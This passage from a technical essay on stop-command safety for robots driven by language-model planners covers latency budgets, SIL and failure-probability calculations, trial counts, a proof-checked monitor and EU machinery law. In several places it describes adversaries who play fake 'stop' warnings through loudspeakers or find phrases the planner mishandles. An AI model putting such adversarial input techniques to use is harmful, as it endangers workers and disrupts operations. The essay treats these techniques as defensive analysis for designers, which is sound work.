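G is the yearly growth in response time. At 7% a year, the response time doubles in ten years, which uses up the whole margin. Dearden suggests 2% for a valve in clean service, or about 22% over ten years. He calls the half rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment.

### A late message counts as a stop

The receiver's watchdog timer limits how long a plant's network can delay a trip signal, because a late message has the same effect as a pressure of 14 bar.

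The limit has to go into the response-time calculation. The OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* entry defines this time as the worst case from sensor to safe state, with errors or failures present. ABB's *Safety function response time*, part of a safety controller's manual, works through an example with a watchdog of 30 milliseconds on each of two network links:

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
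| Input module | 14.5 ms |
| First network link | 15 ms |
| Safety program | 6 ms |
| Second network link | 15 ms |
| Output module | 8 ms |
| Allowance for one fault | 15 ms |
| Total | 73.5 ms |

ABB assumes that a message normally takes at most half the watchdog time. The last line adds the other half once, to allow for a single fault that delays a message until the timer expires. An analogue input, such as a pressure reading, raises the total to 135.5 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the several seconds a valve can take, so a process engineer has little reason to reduce it.

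A limit that is too short causes false trips. ABB recommends measuring the slowest response in a test run and setting the watchdog about 30% above it. SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters* gives 150 milliseconds or more as typical for its drives. If both links used 150 milliseconds and nothing else changed, ABB's total would rise from 73.5 to 253.5 milliseconds.

A watchdog can also protect against the logic solver freezing with its output still holding the valve open. In one arrangement from the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, the program has to keep switching a signal on and off. If the signal stays in either state for longer than, say, a second, a separate device switches off its own output, which can shut down the process. The instructions that produce the signal are spread across widely separated parts of memory, so a fault in any of those parts should disrupt the switching.

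### How far somebody walks in that time

For a robot, engineers turn response time into distance. ISO 13855 sets how far a light beam or scanner's detection zone must be from a dangerous part. The older edition wrote the rule as S = K × T + C. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 version:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the distance, and K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a moving hand or arm. T is the time from detection until the danger has ended. D_DS replaces the old C and covers how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it reacts. Z allows for things like measurement error and worn brakes.

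Leaving out the last two terms, a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds needs

1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m

and one that takes 3 seconds needs 4.8 metres. For a hand, the 0.3-second stop gives 0.6 metres at first. The standard lets engineers recalculate any result above half a metre at walking speed, provided they keep at least half a metre, so the answer is 0.5 metres. The electronics matter more here than in a plant. ABB's 73.5 milliseconds corresponds to 12 centimetres of walking, and the version with longer watchdogs to 41.

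These distances assume that people walk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling, and its rule applies only to people aged 14 or over, so it isn't enough for a home with small children.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards a person. Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second. Its scanner and electronics take 0.1 seconds, and its brakes then slow it at 3 metres per second squared, which takes another 0.5. (These figures are invented.) The person can walk 0.96 metres in that time, and the robot travels

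(1.5 × 0.6) − (½ × 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.53 m

so they need about 1.5 metres between them. Every extra second before braking adds 3.1 metres. If the robot first spends three seconds interpreting a shout, the distance grows to 10.8 metres, longer than many warehouse aisles are wide.

The standard doesn't provide a formula for shouted warnings, and using it for them underestimates the response time. T starts when a sensor detects the person, so it leaves out the time a worker takes to notice the danger and decide to shout.

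### The time it takes to hear a warning

The time budget below follows the spoken word "stop" through a robot that transcribes speech. It allows half a second for the word itself, which matches the length of the short clips used to test speaker verification. The other times are assumptions chosen to show which stages matter, and a developer would have to replace them with measurements from the actual robot.

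| Stage | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The worker says "stop" | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Software waits for silence to confirm the end of speech | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Transcription | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Planner finishes its previous decision | 0 s | 2.0 s |
| Planner reads the warning and answers | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Robot brakes | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 1.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Distance at walking speed | 2.9 m | 10.9 m |

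A faster model shortens only some of these stages. Saying the word alone takes half a second. In that time someone can walk 0.8 metres, farther than the 0.48 metres that a complete scanner stop needs. Even an instantaneous planner would stop the robot later than the scanner if it had to wait for the end of the word. A warning such as "Stop, the motor's overheating!" takes longer to say, although software that transcribes continuously could pass on the first word before the speaker finishes.

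The fourth stage is easy to overlook. In Steinberg and Gal's simulation, the planner receives new audio text at each decision. If a real robot works this way and each decision takes two seconds, a warning that arrives at a random moment waits one second on average before the planner starts to read it. The robot arm that polls an online service for its transcripts has a similar delay, because a finished transcript waits for the next poll.

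Running the models on the robot avoids network delay, but a small onboard computer may take longer to run the same model. Choosing a smaller model to save time may make the robot worse at judging warnings.

A fast movement policy doesn't make the robot respond to the shout any sooner. The lower-level policy in a robot like Pixel could update the arm 50 times a second without receiving any information about the shout. The robot continues the old skill until the planner changes it.

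### Why the average is the wrong number

Suppose a planner answers in one second 99 times out of 100 and takes ten seconds the other time. Its average is 1.09 seconds, in which a person walks 1.7 metres. But the distance has to be 16 metres to protect people every time, because a person can walk that far during the ten-second answer.

Dorzhiev's audio experiment suggests that such slow answers occur. The software waited up to 8.0 seconds for each movement command, a limit Dorzhiev chose to allow time for transcription and planning. One of the 90 runs timed out. Whisper had transcribed the recordings beforehand, so transcription can't explain the timeout. The planner may have been slow, or a message may have gone missing. Either problem could leave a worker waiting for the robot to stop.

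A single time-out is thin evidence for a rate. Still, it shows why the usual test for machines would not suit a planner. Under ISO 13855, an engineer who measures a machine's response takes the highest of ten results. That makes sense for brakes, whose times vary little. If one planner answer in 90 is very late, ten measurements have only about an 11% chance of including one:

1 − (89 ÷ 90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

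A valve usually slows over years, but a remote model can slow within minutes when its servers are busy, so response times measured on a quiet afternoon may be wrong by the next morning.

A watchdog could also limit the planner's delay. The safety controller could halt the robot whenever an answer took more than eight seconds. But if the planner made a decision every five seconds and one in 90 was late, the robot would stop needlessly eight times an hour. The watchdog would also accept an answer that arrived on time but ignored the warning.

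### What the checks cost

Checking that a message comes from a known device takes little time. Tanveer, Sinha and Kuo (2021), in *Secure Links*, sent a hundred messages between two industrial controllers. Authentication took 1.87 milliseconds on average with a lightweight method and 3.03 with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, so a person walking would move three to five millimetres during the check.

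Agreeing on a new key took 373 and 493 milliseconds, long enough to walk 60 to 80 centimetres. The devices therefore need to agree on a key before an emergency.

On very fast networks, authentication costs capacity as well as time. Müller and Doran, in *Protecting PROFINET Cyclic Real-Time Traffic*, studied a network that controls motors in cycles of 250 microseconds. A keyed check on one 256-byte message took about 28 microseconds on a desktop processor. The 17 bytes it added to each message reduced the number of devices that fit in a cycle from five to four. With four devices, the controller has to protect four outgoing messages and check four incoming ones, which takes

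8 × 28.41 ≈ 227 µs

of each 250. Müller and Doran conclude that the protection is feasible in theory, but a small industrial processor would probably need dedicated hardware to keep up.

Checking a voice takes much longer, mainly because the software needs enough speech to compare. In tests, Shangguan and colleagues found an average equal error rate of 31.2% with half a second of speech and 4.7% with three seconds. The half-second check can run alongside transcription and may add almost no delay, but it gives very little evidence of who is speaking. The three-second check needs another 2.5 seconds of speech before any computing starts, which is long enough to walk four metres. The worker must also keep talking during that time, while someone is in danger.

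The limiter in the warehouse design avoids this wait because the voice check can run during the pause. The limiter's word detector still has to recognize the word, so this path is faster than the planner but cannot replace the scanner.

### Which hazards can wait for the planner?

If a robot's whole audio path takes at most eight seconds, and its designer follows the plants' rule of using no more than half the available time, the planner can help with hazards that leave at least 16 seconds to respond. The examples below use invented distances and speeds.

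| Hazard | Time left | What can act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand 20 cm from a gripper, moving at 2 m/s | 0.1 s | Only a limit on force or speed that already applies |
| Person walking, 2 m from an arm | 1.25 s | Scanner and safety controller |
| Robot driving at 1.5 m/s, 6 m from a spill | 4 s | A pause from the word detector, if it is quick |
| Spill spreading at 5 cm/s, 2 m from a parked robot | 40 s | Planner |
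| Motor that will overheat in 10 minutes | 10 min | Planner or a person, with a temperature trip behind them |

In the first row, even the 0.3-second scanner stop is too late. The scanner has to detect the hand at least half a metre away, or the gripper has to be too weak or too slow to injure the hand. A shout of "watch your hand!" may still help, because the person can pull their hand back without waiting for the robot.

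In the two spill examples, the time available depends on the robot as much as on the hazard. The parked robot has 40 seconds to consider a warning, while the one driving towards the spill has four. If the moving robot slowed to 250 millimetres per second as soon as it heard a voice, it would take 24 seconds to cover the same six metres, long enough for the planner to read the warning, look for the spill and ask somebody.

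## How can each path be shown to work?

A fast safety path is useful only if it works when needed. Engineers can estimate the chance that a plant's trip will fail because the trip has a written specification, very simple logic, parts with known failure rates and a regular test. A planner that responds to warnings has hardly any of these, so showing that it works requires a different kind of evidence.

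### What a plant checks

Engineers write down what the vessel's trip must do before anyone buys equipment for it. They specify the transmitter, the 14-bar limit, the valve, the time allowed for closing it, the acceptable rate of false trips and the conditions for a reset. An assessor can later check the finished trip against each requirement.

The logic is just as easy to check. With one transmitter it amounts to

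trip if pressure ≥ 14 bar

A tester can try the logic with pressures on both sides of the limit, a broken wire and an impossible reading, and be fairly sure of having seen everything it can do. Engineers also buy certified parts, for which an outside body has assessed the failure rate and the maker's development process. A trip isn't certified just because its valve is, though, since the grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve.

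Some faults develop later, such as a shutdown valve that seizes while standing open. To find them, technicians run a proof test, applying a test pressure to the transmitter and checking that the valve closes in time. If it doesn't, they repair it.

### From a failure rate to a safety integrity level

Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that the system's own diagnostics don't detect, and T the time between proof tests. At a time t after a test, the chance that the trip has already failed is about λt. The average over the whole interval is

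PFDavg = λT ÷ 2

PFDavg stands for the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the trip fails when the plant needs it. Take λ as 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one such fault in 114 years, and a test every year:

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

The trip would fail about once in 230 emergencies, which puts it in the band for SIL 2.

| Level | Average chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use |
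|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A system can't qualify for the level on λT/2 alone, because λT/2 covers only random hardware faults. A logic solver programmed to trip at 41 bar instead of 14 has the same λ as a correct one. The standards try to prevent such mistakes with rules about how a company develops and checks its systems. This part of the assessment is less conclusive, since following a good procedure doesn't prove that the program is right.

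Testing matters as much as the quality of the parts. If nobody tests the trip for ten years, its average chance of failure rises to about 0.044 and it drops to SIL 1. An incomplete test is also costly. Suppose the yearly test finds nine faults in ten, and the tenth stays hidden until the plant replaces the equipment after ten years:

(0.9 × 0.00438) + (0.1 × 0.0438) ≈ 0.0083

The trip is still SIL 2, but it's nearly twice as likely to fail.

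### Why a second channel helps less than expected

With a second transmitter, logic solver and valve, either channel can trip the plant. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and the average is (λT)² ÷ 3, or 0.000026. On that assumption, adding the second channel raises the calculated rating from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

Real channels share some causes of failure, such as deposits that plug both transmitters or a technician who calibrates both wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers write β for the fraction of failures that the channels share. If β is 10%,

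PFDavg ≈ [(1 − β)λT]² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 ≈ 0.00046

About 95% of that comes from the shared part. The second channel makes the trip ten times better, compared with 170 times in the calculation that assumed independence. If every failure is shared, the first term disappears and the result goes back to 0.0044, so the second channel adds nothing.

Plants also use voting, in which the trip acts only when enough channels agree. The table shows four arrangements with the same λ and yearly test, assuming that a shared fault disables every channel.

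| Arrangement | No failures shared | 10% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Two, either can trip | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | 0.0044 |
| Two, both must agree | 0.0088 | 0.0083 | 0.0044 |
| Three, any two can trip | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | 0.0044 |

Requiring both channels to agree makes the trip more likely to fail when it is needed, and plants accept this only to avoid false trips. Suppose each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, and 10% of these signals occur in both channels at once. If either channel can trip the plant alone, there are about 19 false trips in a century. If both must agree, there is about one, caused by a false signal in both channels at once, provided that technicians quickly repair any channel that has failed alone.

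### Two warnings from one loudspeaker are one vote

A robot's designer might copy this and require two warnings before the robot stops. That works if the warnings come from independent sources, but one loudspeaker can play both. If it does, β is 100% and the second warning adds nothing, like the second channel in the last column of the table. The planners in Steinberg and Gal's simulation seem to have made the mistake of counting messages instead of sources, since they stopped more often for two different phrases than for one repeated phrase.

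Independent sources are hard to count. A robot that locates sounds would mistake two loudspeakers on opposite sides of an aisle for two people. Two honest workers may both shout because they heard the same faulty siren. A smoke detector and a shout have few accidental causes in common, but somebody with a smoke canister can set off the detector and make a worker shout. Engineers estimate β from accidental faults, but an attacker who can reach both sources can raise it to 100%.

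Voting also costs the robot true warnings. The delivery driver who alone can see a rack leaning has nobody to second the warning.

Checks inside the robot can share failures in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues warn that if several safety layers rely on one language model, a single weakness may defeat them all. They treat the calculated guarantee as too cautious in that case, because it would be lower than the true one. That is correct for their design, where harm gets through if any layer fails. Three layers with a 99% guarantee each give a combined guarantee of 97%, which rises to 99% if their failures coincide.

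If a check and its backup each miss one hazard in 100, both will miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if they always miss the same hazards. A designer who adds a second copy of the planner as a backup should expect a figure close to one in 100. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the motion check on a model of the robot's physics that shares no parameters with the planner.

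### How many trials would a planner need?

The formula λT/2 doesn't work for a planner. It suits a valve, which can pass a test and fail later. A planner's mistakes are in the model from the start and appear when an input triggers them, so the tester needs a sample of inputs.

Suppose a tester gives the planner n independent trials with true warnings, and it responds correctly to all of them. If its real chance of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

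(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Thirty trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1, the lowest rate a plant may claim for an operator's response to an ordinary alarm. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes 300 trials without a failure, and 0.001 takes 3,000. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so 300 trials with one failure support only 0.016.

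Some robot functions have a limit on hourly dangerous failures instead. A protective stop normally needs fewer than 10⁻⁶ per hour. To support that by observation alone, a planner would have to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or about four months for a fleet of 1,000.

False stops need their own trials, but a limit on them can be impossible to meet alongside a limit on missed warnings. If false warnings match the true ones in wording and camera image, a planner that misses fewer than one in 100 true warnings will also stop for more than 99 in 100 false ones. However many trials the developer runs, the planner can pass both tests only if it has another source of evidence.

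The trials also have to be independent. Dorzhiev's 90 audio runs used only three sentences, so they are closer to three trials as evidence about new sentences. Three clean trials can't support any bound below 63%. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the steps within a single run aren't independent either, because each of an agent's steps depends on what came before. Some statistical methods tolerate this dependence, but Bensalem and colleagues say nobody has yet extended those methods to layered checks on runs of varying length. Until someone does, it seems safer to count a whole run as one trial.

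### What an attacker or an update does to the estimate

The 3/n bound assumes that the test warnings come from the same mix as the warnings the robot will hear, but an attacker doesn't sample from that mix. Suppose a planner mishandles ten of 10,000 plausible phrases. A tester who tries 300 at random has about a 74% chance of missing all ten, and would then correctly report that the failure rate for ordinary warnings is below 1%. An attacker who finds one of the ten can use it every time and make the planner fail on close to 100% of attempts, which is how Dorzhiev's filter failed.

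A developer should probably hire people to attack the planner. But if they find nothing, that doesn't establish a percentage chance that later attacks will fail, because they may not have looked hard enough and the next attacker may have a better idea.

The plant's λT/2 doesn't account for attackers either. A valve's failure rate was no help in predicting what the TRITON intruders could do once they were changing the safety controllers' programs. But they first had to break into an engineering workstation, whereas anyone within earshot of a robot can choose its audio input.

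A model update also invalidates the estimate. Bensalem and colleagues say that the structure of their safety argument still holds after an update, but that the developer has to measure the probabilities again from new runs. Engineers can judge a replacement valve by the record of thousands of others of the same type, but a new version of a model has no such record, since training that fixes the response to one phrase may break the response to another. A robot that reaches its planner over a provider's interface also needs a fixed model version, or the test record may describe a model that is no longer running.

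Repeating the tests for each new planner takes a lot of work. A developer who replaces the planner four times a year, and wants 3,000 clean trials for missed hazards and another 3,000 for false stops each time, needs 24,000 trials a year. This is easy in simulation. With a physical robot, staging 3,000 hazards at five minutes each would take 250 hours, and that would cover only one model version and one kind of error.

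### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

For a small program, a proof can replace most of the trials. *LEANSAFEHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor for robots that work beside people. Rashid wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proofs cover the same definitions that the monitor runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a mathematical model.

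The monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, the robot's operating mode and an emergency signal. It uses these to assign one of four risk levels, each with its own response.

| Risk level | What leads to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody present, or a person at a safe distance | Continue |
| Warning | A person inside the outer distance limit, or too much speed | Reduce speed |
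| Danger | A person inside the inner limit, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | The emergency signal is on | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved the following properties for every choice of limits and every set of readings:

- The monitor chooses only responses that the policy allows at the computed risk level.
- It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the computed risk is "safe".
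- It chooses the mildest response that the policy allows.
- The same readings always lead to the same response.
- An additional violation never lowers the risk level.

These proofs use no deep mathematics, but together they cover more cases than any test could. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven scenarios, and its responses matched the proofs.

The word "computed" in the list matters because the theorems don't cover whether the readings are accurate. If a scanner reports a person five metres away who is really half a metre away, the monitor lets the robot continue and every theorem remains true. Rashid leaves out how the readings get from the sensors to the monitor, and makes whoever builds the robot responsible for choosing suitable limits. For example, Rashid describes an inner distance limit smaller than the outer one as the intended setting, but doesn't list it among the proved results.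 The monitor also judges each set of readings separately, so the proofs don't cover its response time or late readings. Rashid has not yet connected it to live sensors or a physical robot.

In the proof, the emergency signal is an input that is either true or false. If the signal comes from a stop button over its own wire, the proof is valuable because pressing the button is certain to produce the right command. If it comes from a word detector, a recording of "stop" also turns the signal on, and the robot is certain to stop when it shouldn't. The proofs for AuthGuard-R, the gate that compares actions with a signed mission, have a similar limit because they assume that the provenance labels are correct.

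This method would suit the limiter in the warehouse design well. Its rule, "at most one pause in any ten minutes", is a short statement about a clock and a counter, and Lean could check a program against it. The planner has no such statement to prove, because nobody can write down exactly which sentences, in which scenes, amount to a real warning.

### What the functional-safety standards cover

Standards committees have started to address AI in safety functions, but the requirements are unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI that is part of a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use to design a safety function. Nemko, a certification company, notes that a technical report gives guidance, not mandatory requirements.

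A robot with a laser scanner and a separate safety controller falls under the second use, no matter how its planner works. If the planner is the only thing that responds to "stop", and the manufacturer counts on that response for safety, the robot arguably falls under the first use, where the manufacturer has to justify the planner itself.

The successor is a series of technical specifications numbered TS 22440. DIN, the German standards body, says in its entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that this part will set requirements for the same three uses and work alongside existing functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the work also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, which would include false warnings. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of voting and comments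 on 11 April 2026.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety rules for machinery and will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Several of its requirements match the plant's principles. Nothing may impede the stopping of moving parts or prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command. A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software.

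Control systems must withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Someone playing "stop" through a loudspeaker to disrupt a robot is surely foreseeable by now, but the rule covers this only if the false stop creates a hazard. It does if a humanoid falls or an arm drops its load, but probably not if a wheeled robot is left standing in an aisle. On this reading, the law does little about semantic denial of service as long as the robot stops safely.

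The regulation treats machine learning more strictly when it performs a safety function. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that need an assessment by an outside body. Two of them cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a planner qualifies if its weights stay fixed after delivery. A manufacturer can avoid the question by having a conventional safety controller perform the stop, which is a sensible design anyway.

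In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where the full rules for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, the change took effect on 27 July and the machinery rules still start to apply in January 2027.

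The same law narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on the maker's stated purpose, and a component meant only for convenience or user assistance doesn't qualify. A company might therefore sell a planner as a conversational assistant and say nothing about safety. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so it could cover that planner if the robot had no other way to stop.

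The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal of machinery from the AI Act's main list deeply concerning. Its worry about weak requirements is fair, because nobody can judge rules that the Commission has yet to write. But machinery would have had to wait until 2028 even if it had stayed on the list, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to 2 August of that year.

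Industry associations have also asked to postpone the outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions under the machinery rules until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on the subject. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposes any delay. The industry has a practical point, since EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI yet existed under those rules. An outside assessor can therefore be asked to approve a planner's response to warnings before there is an agreed test for it.
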